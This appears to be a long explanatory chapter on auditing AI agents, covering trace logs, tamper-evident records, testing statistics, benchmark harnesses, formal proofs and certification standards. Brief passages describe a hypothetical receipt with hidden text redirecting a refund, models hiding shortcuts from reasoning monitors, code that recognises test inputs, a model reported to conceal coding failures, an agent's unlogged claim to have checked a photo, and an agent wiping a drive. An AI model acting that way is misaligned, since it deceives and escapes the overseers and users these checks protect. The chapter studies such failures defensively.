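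The agent's statement that it checked the photo is doubtful because the log has no entry for a call to the image-reading tool. If the model can see an image only by calling that tool, either the agent never looked at the photo or the logging software missed the call. An investigator would have to confirm that every image passes through the logged tool before concluding that the statement was false.

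### The log, the agent's account and the visible reasoning

A single log file may contain three kinds of record that people often confuse:

- Infrastructure entries, which software around the model writes whenever a request, tool call or approval passes through it.
- The agent's own account of its work, such as "I checked your photo".
- The model's visible reasoning, the text that many models write while working towards an answer.

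Wang and colleagues classify the links in a trace by source. A link is "instrumented" if the surrounding software emitted it, "declared" if the agent reported it, and "inferred" if a person or another model worked it out afterwards. They consider declared links the weakest and include visible reasoning among them, because the model produced that text and nobody observed the computation behind it. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

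Infrastructure software also logs the agent's statements, so they are easy to mistake for stronger evidence than they are. The entry at 10:09:43 is good evidence that the agent sent the customer that sentence, but no evidence that the sentence is true.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, similarly distinguish after-the-fact rationalisations from testable explanations. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning cites the policy's 60-day limit. An investigator can change 60 to 10 in a copy of the policy and run the task again. If the agent still proposes a refund 17 days after delivery, the limit probably did not drive the decision.

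Visible reasoning is still useful because it can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but training could make it less informative. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases, so the reasoning would fail Jacovi and Miller's causal test.

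*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for overseeing the most advanced models. The shop's investigators can reasonably use visible reasoning for leads, which they then check against the infrastructure log entries or by experiment.

### How much detail to record

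Software can log a run at several levels of detail. The table applies Wang and colleagues' levels to the refund:

| Level | What the refund log would contain | Main use | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | One request, completed, €120 refunded | Counting cases and rough audits | Doesn't show where a failure began |
| Step | Lookup, retrieval, check, approval and refund, in order | Debugging | Order alone doesn't show that one step depended on another |
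| Tool call and its parameters | Order number, amount and card sent to the payment company, and where each value came from | Blocking unsafe actions | Stores sensitive values, and tracking their origin takes extra software |
| Claim | "Faulty goods are refundable for 60 days", matched to a policy section | Checking facts | Someone has to judge whether the source supports the claim |
| Passage or token | The exact words that fed into each part of the output | Tracing subtle influences | The most expensive to record |

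Logs should have separate entries for parameters because attackers can hide instructions in material an agent reads. Suppose the customer attaches a receipt with hidden text that tells the agent to send the money to a different card. A step-level log would show that the agent read the receipt and later issued a refund, and both steps would look normal. If the software also tracks where the card number came from, it can detect that the number came from an attachment and stop the payment. Wang and colleagues describe several research systems that do this tracking while the agent runs.

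Wang and colleagues advise companies that want auditable agents to log at the level of steps, and to spend the money that finer logging would take on the ability to replay a run and a fixed procedure for judging whether sources support claims. An ordinary log already records what each step used and produced, so more detail helps later investigations less than one might expect. Logging every token would not reveal whether the policy passage changed the decision, because that depends on what would have happened without the passage.

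Investigators would replay the refund by restoring the same model and instructions and connecting the agent to a dummy payment tool, so that no money moves. They would then remove the policy passage and run the task several times, since a model's answer can vary between runs. If the agent keeps proposing the refund, the passage wasn't necessary for that proposal. Each suspected influence requires its own set of reruns, and the method fails if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model.

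There is no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the logging software on staged runs by comparing its trace with a complete record made by a second program. None of the 25 benchmark entries in their catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence and tool calls to the final action and any repair.

### Logs that the operator can edit

The shop runs the agent and also keeps its log, so after a dispute an employee could delete the approval check or move an entry. Al-Refai and colleagues list tamper-evident logs among the requirements for accountable agents in settings such as power grids and vehicles. But Wang and colleagues found that the published descriptions of the research systems they compared do not establish that any of them produces tamper-evident or attested traces. Without these protections, an operator could edit, shorten or reorder a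 trace afterwards without detection. This matters little to an engineer debugging her own agent, but a great deal to an auditor or a customer in a dispute.

The finding is about what researchers report, and their descriptions may omit protections that the software has. The survey is also selective, because Wang and colleagues started from 15 chosen works and followed citations. No second person independently checked their coding, and 17 of the 71 works had not been peer reviewed. Commercial products outside the survey may do better.

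A hash chain would protect a run log as well as it protects an audit trail, provided someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash. Wang and colleagues suggest that a company could commit to only the structure of a trace, meaning its entries, their links and their order. An outsider could then detect a deleted or reordered entry without seeing the customer's messages.

### Whether a log answers the question

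An intact, detailed log may still lack the fact an investigator needs. In December 2025, for example, there were reports that the coding agent Antigravity had wiped a user's D drive. The damage was obvious, but it did not show who or what had authorised the command. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses this incident to motivate a benchmark that tests whether the records of an agent's decision are sufficient to answer a governance question about it.

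The benchmark divides that question into eight properties. For the refund, they would be:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the agent requested and what actually happened
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data and accounts the agent touched
- which versions of the model, instructions and tools were live
- how strongly the record verifies these facts, for example by a signature or only by a written account

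Solozobov generated 64 artificial cases by combining eight kinds of record, such as provenance graphs, signed delegations and audit trails, with eight conditions. The record is complete in one condition, and in the other seven a program damages it, for instance by removing the approval chain or the policy, making identities conflict, or leaving only the final action. Because the damage is known, the program can label each property without a human judge.

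A check "overclaims" when it calls the evidence sufficient although at least one property that the question requires is missing, incomplete, hidden or contradictory. Solozobov tested five simple checks and one scorer that examines each property:

| Check | Cases it called sufficient, out of 64 | Of these, wrongly | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 48 | 75% |
| The record fits a valid format | 56 | 48 | 75% |
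| A ledger or signed record exists | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| Four standard types of document all exist | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| The record passes the validator for its own type | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Property-by-property scorer | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The ledger check failed on every case with a missing approval chain, a missing policy or conflicting identities. A company could make the same mistake with the refund log if it treated a valid hash chain as proof that somebody was authorized to approve the payment.

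The 75% figure is weak evidence of how often companies make this mistake. Solozobov deliberately damaged 56 of the 64 records, so a rule that always answered "sufficient" would overclaim 87.5% of the time. He also created the evidence model behind the benchmark, and the benchmark's labels follow from his rules. He acknowledges that the cases are not a sample of real incidents and that high scores would not establish legal compliance.

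The results also give less support to examining each property than the headline comparison suggests. The stricter simple checks got every verdict right, as did the scorer. Solozobov writes that these checks avoid overclaiming by abstaining from most claims of sufficiency, but only eight cases were sufficient, and the checks found all eight. The scorer's advantage is that it is also designed to identify what is missing. It classified 56.25% of the individual properties correctly, and only 25% for the question of what the agent requested and did. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence against accepting a log just because it exists, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

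### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help monitor it once it is on the market, and help the organisation using it oversee its operation. For most systems, the provider decides the exact contents. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

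High-risk systems are those with uses listed in the Act's Annex III and those in certain products that already come under EU safety law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, summarises the Annex III fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would normally need Article 12 logs, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary customer service.

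The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the wording of Article 12 alone but postponed it:

| System | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

No provider has to comply with Article 12 yet. A system put on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendments also let the European Commission limit the logging duty for some products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. Article 12 does not apply directly to machinery, which the amendments moved to a separate list.

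Article 12 doesn't prescribe a file format or require tamper-evident logs, which leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Wang and colleagues draw on two general-purpose standards. PROV-DM, from the web standards body W3C, describes how people, activities and things contributed to a result. For example, it can record that a lookup used an order number and generated a delivery date. OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for monitoring software, records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end and joins the spans into a trace. Neither was built to record whether a passage supports a claim. ISO/IEC JTC 1 has drafted a standard specifically for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

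### Privacy, retention and access

The refund log contains a customer's purchases, part of their payment details and perhaps a photograph of their kitchen. Other traces hold passwords, confidential documents and an agent's stored memories of earlier conversations. Wang and colleagues warn that such logs can become a security and compliance risk. They recommend recording less, encrypting what remains, removing identities where possible, restricting access and deleting entries on a schedule.

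The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. EU data-protection law also forbids keeping personal data in the logs for longer than necessary. Six months may be too short for some harms. The mortgage customer complained months after talking to BankGPT, and a bank that deleted its run logs promptly might have had nothing left to examine. A company could delete photographs and messages early and keep the sequence of tool calls and approvals for longer, provided it keeps any logs the Act covers for the minimum period.

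If the customer's message is part of a hashed log entry, deleting it breaks the chain that makes tampering evident. To avoid this, the software can store the message separately and log only a hash of the message combined with random data, so that nobody can identify a short message by guessing. Deleting the message then leaves the chain intact, but later auditors can't read what the customer wrote. Wang and colleagues note that removing sensitive material may remove what a verifier needs.

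Different readers need different parts of the log. An engineer fixing the order lookup doesn't need the photograph, and an outside auditor may need the approvals for a thousand refunds but few of the messages. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give a national authority the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these, the European Union has given the office power to inspect premises, copy records and order a company to retain data. Article 12 gives customers no right to read the logs, though data-protection law generally entitles them to a copy of their own personal data.

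Different companies may also control different parts of the record. The shop has the customer's request and Ruiz's approval, the model's supplier may hold reasoning that it doesn't show to the shop, and the payment company knows whether the €120 arrived. An investigator may need all three to reconstruct one refund, so the shop should arrange access in its contracts before anything goes wrong.

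## Test results and outputs that can be checked

The log of 20 March records how the shop's agent handled one refund. To predict how the agent will handle the next thousand, the shop can test it on cases where somebody knows the right result. Sometimes a user doesn't need such a prediction, because the answer comes with enough evidence for her to check it directly.

### What a score describes

A score describes one version of one system, on one set of tasks, under one scoring rule. Suppose the shop reports that its agent got 98% of refunds right. A reader needs to know that the shop tested the current model with version 14 of its instructions, on 500 requests from February, and counted a refund as right if the correct amount went to the correct card. If the shop also required the agent to have read the right policy, the same 500 runs might score 90%. Once the shop switches to version 15,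 both figures describe a system it no longer runs.

Scoring rules can differ from what a reader would assume. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation, is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be true, because not everyone solves every game and the score also depends on how many actions a player takes.

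### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the shop tests its agent on n refunds and sees no failures. The agent may still fail sometimes, but a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it fails.

If the agent fails with probability p on each trial, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the shop needs enough trials that such an agent would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run:

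(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact calculation is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the shop needs 2,995 clean trials.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule for 95% confidence and a stricter one, about 4.6/p, for 99%:

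| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target. Strictly, the calculation instead gives the chance that a bad system would pass. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidate agents fail exactly 1 time in 1,000 and the other ten never fail. About 50 of the 990 would pass the test by luck, so most of the agents that passed would be bad. The shop's confidence after a clean test should therefore depend partly on how confident it had reason to be beforehand.

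The bound is useful for reading published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in a test with difficult or impossible tasks. That result would rule out failure rates above about 3% if there were 100 trials, and above 0.1% if there were 3,000. The older model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, so even 100 trials would be strong evidence of improvement. However, Sol ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so readers can credit the new model with the whole difference only if it also ran without them.

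### When the bound fails

The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle. Suppose all 2,995 of the shop's test requests were in English, but 10% of its customers write in other languages. Suppose also that the agent gets 1 in 50 of those customers' refunds wrong. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, twice the rate the test seemed to rule out. Adding more English requests to the test would not reveal the problem.

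Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as the tested ones, and that a close resemblance is not enough. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's operating records leave that mode out because it isn't part of normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs in a customer's application, the software will fail each time, even though the records matched the application in every other respect.

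This requirement matters more when the target failure rate is lower. If the test leaves out a kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the total, those requests can add up to 1 in 100,000 to the failure rate. The shop can ignore that if it is testing for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but a company that claims 1 failure in 10 million cannot.

Dependence between trials also weakens the evidence. The shop might produce its 2,995 cases from 60 real requests by writing about 50 variants of each with different names and amounts. If the agent handles all the variants of a request in the same way, the shop has in effect run only 60 trials, which can only rule out failure rates above about 5%.

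The test cases may also have been in a model's training data, and none of the companies in the transparency index disclosed enough for outsiders to rule this out. Benchmark designers try to prevent this by keeping tasks secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize reports the best scores only on private and semi-private tasks. Secrecy is harder to maintain with commercial models, because testing a model on its supplier's servers means sending the supplier the tasks.

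The shop also has to detect every failure. If its checker misses one failure in five, 2,995 apparently clean trials rule out a failure rate of 1.25 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. That is a small loss, but a checker that always misses one kind of failure is far worse. If it compares only amounts, it will pass every refund of the right amount that goes to the wrong card, however many trials the shop runs.

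Finally, the result applies only to the system the shop tested. Suppose the agent fails on trial 2,000, an engineer corrects its instructions, and the next 995 trials are clean. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat each repaired program as a new one. On that view, the shop has 995 clean trials of the new agent, enough to rule out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. If it had left the agent alone and counted the failure, it would have needed about 4,740 trials with no second failure to rule out 1 in 1,000. A supplier's update to a model likewise restarts the count, but customers don't know this if the supplier doesn't tell them about the update.

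Even a careful check of these conditions can miss something. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid making a program depend on GPS signals and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

### The limit for rare failures

Safety engineers often count failures per hour of operation. If the shop's agent handles 100 refunds an hour, one failure in 1,000 hours is one failure in 100,000 refunds. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) reports that statistical testing before release can generally show failure rates of 10^-3 to 10^-4 per hour, or one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The target for software that could contribute to a plane crash is 10^-9 per flying hour, or one failure in a billion hours.

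Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long testing would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Ten copies running in parallel would take 114,155 years. Habli and colleagues quote the same figure for a single copy with a target of 10^-9 failures per hour. The zero-failure bound requires about three times the average wait, or some 342,000 years for the ten copies.

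Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs to examine whether developers could reach the target faster by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. The first program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over the recorded repairs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

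Some of these obstacles are smaller for AI software. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. They also found that testing becomes feasible for a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years.

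But they warned that somebody has to decide whether each answer is correct, and for AI this is often the part that takes the most work. To rule out an error rate of one wrong refund in a million, the shop would need 3 million trials without an error. Checking each one for a minute would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A program could check them faster, but it would have to recognise every kind of failure.

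Software may be much more reliable than testing can show. Habli and colleagues mention case studies suggesting that some programs fail less than once in 10 million hours, but the studies rely on operating data that nobody has before release. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

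Most uses of AI don't need aviation's standard of reliability. A shop that can tolerate one bad refund in 1,000 can test in a few weeks whether an AI system meets that limit, but testing alone can't establish the reliability needed to control an aircraft or a reactor.

### Testing the model and testing the system

Two systems built on the same model can perform very differently. Benchmarks run a model inside a harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software that controls a model's tools, its memory between requests and its context. ARC Prize uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness uses features that the model's supplier designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between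 moves and summarises long conversations.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest pairs of scores, and ARC Prize published the earlier ones for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

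OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

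OpenAI recommends that people compare models using the settings in its own products. This raises its scores, but it is good advice for someone who is going to use ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, which is good practice for comparing models under equal conditions. The shop can't predict from either score how its refund agent will perform, because it has written its own instructions and connected its own tools, so it has to test the agent it will actually run.

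Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on questions about voting. About 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten.

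Part of the test used a developer interface, through which companies connect their own software to a model. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit answered that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the interface doesn't explain Claude's error rate. The researchers could settle this by publishing scores for the same questions asked on the same days through both interfaces. Either way, the developer-interface results would matter to a company building a voter-information service on Claude, because its users would get whatever safeguards that interface provides.

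### Right once and right every time

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an average score can hide unreliable behaviour. A stricter scoring rule counts a question as passed only if the model answers it correctly on every one of several tries.

How far a score falls under the stricter rule depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time on one try, and a tester asks every question five times. If the model always fails on the same 3% of questions, it will still get 97% of the questions right all five times. If it has an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it will get only about 86% (0.97^5) right all five times. In the first case, a company could find the difficult questions and send them to a person. In the second, the model could get any question wrong, so the company would have to check the answers.

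The figure a user needs depends on how she uses the system. Someone who asks a single question needs the single-try rate. A company that has an agent read the same form every morning needs to know how likely it is to go a month without an error. If the agent has an independent 3% chance of an error each morning, it has only about a 40% chance of getting through 30 mornings without one.

Repeating a question word for word doesn't show whether the answer depends on the wording. The shop could also rephrase each request, or photograph the same kettle from another angle, and pass the agent on a case only if it handles every version correctly. These versions measure consistency, but they don't count as further independent trials for the zero-failure bound.

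### Answers that come with a check

Sometimes a user can verify an answer without knowing how often the system is right. Suppose a program has to divide wedding guests between two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with. If it finds a plan, the host can check it by reading the two lists. If no plan exists, the program can always prove this by naming a ring with an odd number of guests in which each has quarrelled with the next. In the simplest case, three guests have all quarrelled with one another, so two of them would have to share a table. Computer scientists call a program like this a certifying algorithm because it supplies evidence, called a certificate, that a person or a simpler program can check without understanding the original program or trusting whoever wrote it.

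Machine-checked proofs work the same way in mathematics. Lean, a widely used proof checker, requires an author to write both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can rerun the check on their own computer.

The four colour theorem is a well-known example. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases. That was too many to check by hand, and some mathematicians were reluctant to accept the proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version that the proof checker Coq could verify from beginning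 to end.

If Gonthier's version had contained a false step, Coq would have rejected it no matter who wrote it. The same applies when an AI model writes the proof, even though these models sometimes produce convincing but false arguments. A checked proof therefore passes Jacovi and Miller's causal test about as well as any evidence can. A reader has to trust only the checker, including the computer that runs it, and the formal statement of the theorem.

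People need to check the formal statement because a proof checker cannot verify that it matches what they mean by the theorem. If the definition of a map had allowed at most four regions, Coq would have accepted a very short proof that gave each region its own colour, which would have been correct but useless. Experts therefore have to read the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. They should also confirm that the author has added no convenient assumptions. Lean lets authors mark a gap with a placeholder while they work, and it can list the assumptions that a finished proof depends on.

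Code with tests offers weaker evidence of the same general kind. A customer who receives a refund calculator with 200 tests can run them herself, but they cover only 200 inputs. If the same AI agent wrote the code and the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. It could even write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, so tests that the agent never saw are better evidence.

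An agent's report that the tests passed is weaker still, because it is only the agent's own account of its work. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. The report is second-hand and leaves the comparison unclear, but Owen's advice to run the tests and read the changes before accepting the code is sound regardless.

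### Proving something about a whole model

A Lean proof establishes one result and gives no assurance about the next answer from the same AI. Formal verification can cover every answer that a model might give, but only for a property that somebody has written down. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, a study of how investors respond to such proofs, give the example of software that recommends investments:

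For every possible input x: if x describes a risk-averse investor, then f(x) is a low-risk portfolio.

Here f is the model. A program called a solver takes the model and the property as one logical formula and searches for an input that violates the property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for all inputs, so the developer doesn't need 3/p trials or a representative sample. If the property is false, the solver can return a specific example of an investor who would get a risky portfolio, and the developer can work on that case.

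Tausch and colleagues write that a verified system will work correctly in all real-world situations, which is true only if "correctly" means "in accordance with the property". The proof would still hold if the adviser put every cautious investor into the same overpriced fund, provided the formula counted that fund as low-risk, or if the questionnaire classified a cautious pensioner as risk-seeking. The proof also covers only f, so the software around the model could still send the order to the wrong account. System-level testing could find all of these faults.

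Verification is also technically difficult and takes a lot of computing, as Tausch and colleagues acknowledge. For a general-purpose language model, the property to be verified can also be hard to state formally. "Never recommends a high-risk portfolio to a risk-averse investor" can be written as a formula once someone has defined the terms, but "gives good advice" has no agreed definition. Developers can more easily verify narrow properties of the software around a model. For instance, they could prove that the shop's payment tool never sends more than €100 without an approval, whatever the model proposes.

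### What citations expose and what they miss

Most useful answers have no formal proof, and a list of sources is often the best available substitute. Lawyers have had particular reason to check such lists. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) counts more than 1,500 legal cases involving AI hallucinations and examines how the New York courts have responded. It distinguishes errors that appear in an AI-drafted document (errors of commission), such as an invented case or a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as leaving out a binding precedent.

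A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking it up. If the case exists, she has to read it to find out whether the quotation is accurate and whether the judgment supports the argument. This takes longer, and if she is in a hurry, she may stop after confirming that the case is real. Still, each citation gives her something definite to check.

Checking the citations in a brief doesn't show a lawyer which precedents are missing. Williams reports that one New York judge considers such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, which may ignore binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division. A brief can lose because of one omitted case even if all its citations are accurate. A quick independent search would catch some of the most obvious gaps, so Williams slightly overstates the difficulty in concluding that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed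 to do. But the lawyer could not be sure that nothing was missing without doing the research herself, and then the tool would have saved her little time.

Williams adds that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, because a judgment about one piece of writing doesn't generalise. That is right for a single brief, but a law firm can still measure the tool that writes the briefs, and Williams also calls for error rates and shared benchmarks. The firm could pick 300 of the tool's briefs at random and have its researchers redo each one from scratch. If they found no missed precedent, the firm could say with 95% confidence that this version of the tool misses precedent in fewer than 1% of briefs of that kind.

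## Standards, audits and certificates

A law firm that redoes 300 briefs can learn how often its own tool misses a precedent. A hospital that buys scan-reading software can seldom test it as thoroughly, and its patients can't test it. Both may have to rely on a certificate, a signed statement by an assessor that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. The certificate's value as evidence depends on what the standard covers, how closely the assessor looked and who paid for the assessment.

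### From good practice to a certificate

Standards writers usually start from what good engineers already do. They turn these practices into objectives, and for each objective they specify the work a developer must do and the records it must keep. An assessor compares the records with the objectives and, if satisfied, approves the work or issues a certificate.

DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software, shows how this works. Engineers first decide how bad the consequences would be if the software failed. The answer sets the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of those someone independent must verify:

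| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Verified independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 25 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 14 |
| C | Major | 57 | 2 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Some of the objectives concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose the shop's payment tool had to meet them, and its code contains the rule "hold the refund if the amount is above €100 and nobody has approved it". At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, and one large unapproved refund is enough for that. At level B, they must also make the rule come out both ways, which takes two tests. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three:

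| Above €100? | Approval missing? | Refund held? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

The top two rows differ only in the approval, and the top and bottom rows differ only in the amount, so together they show that both matter. The developer files the test results with a report of which code the tests covered. Someone who didn't write the code checks them, and the aviation authority can inspect the file before it approves the equipment.

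None of the three tests would reveal that a customer can get €120 without approval by asking for two refunds of €60. If nobody wrote a requirement about split refunds, the shop could meet the coverage objective and still lose money. Coverage is even less informative for a language model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The model runs much the same code whatever the question, so a single test may execute nearly all of that code.

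### A failure rate beside each level

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches failure rates to its levels. Habli and colleagues reproduce its table of safety integrity levels, which separates functions that run continuously, such as controlling a motor's speed, from functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown:

| Integrity level | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour | On demand: chance of failing when needed |
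|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |

A level 3 shutdown system should therefore fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies.

Engineers can often support such figures for hardware, because parts corrode and wear out at rates that industry databases record. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in its specification or design, and no database gives the failure rate for a program that nobody has used yet. Testing helps only with the easier targets in the table. About 3,000 independent trials without a failure would support a level 3 claim for a shutdown function. But even level 1 for a continuous function allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is ten times stricter than the best rate that testing can generally show before release.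 To support a level 1 claim, one machine would have to run for about 34 years without a failure.

For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes development and checking methods that become more rigorous as the level rises. A developer can show that it used the methods for level 3, but a buyer who sees "level 3" beside a failure rate in the table may easily suppose that someone measured the rate. DO-178B guards against this misreading by stating explicitly that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for that software.

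### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations that develop or use AI. An organisation that wants a certificate writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It chooses controls from a list in the standard and justifies any it leaves out. It also audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what it has written down. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

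An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, not its products. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company could keep its certificate while selling a mediocre model if it had assessed the risks, accepted them and documented the decision. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and has released several models since. The original auditors could check whether Anthropic had a procedure for assessing new models, but could not examine those later models.

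The EU AI Act draws a similar line in its duties for providers of high-risk systems, most of which start to apply in December 2027:

| | Quality management (Article 17) | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The provider | One high-risk system |
| Contents | Procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reports, and a list of who is accountable | Architecture, data, expected accuracy, known limits, and signed and dated test reports |
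| Kind of evidence | Process | Mostly product |

The division is not perfectly clean, because the technical documentation must also describe how the provider developed the system.

For most uses in the Act's Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance with both duties and signs a declaration. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment under other safety laws. A CE mark on software that ranks job applicants is therefore not evidence that anyone outside the provider has examined it.

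### The inductive gap

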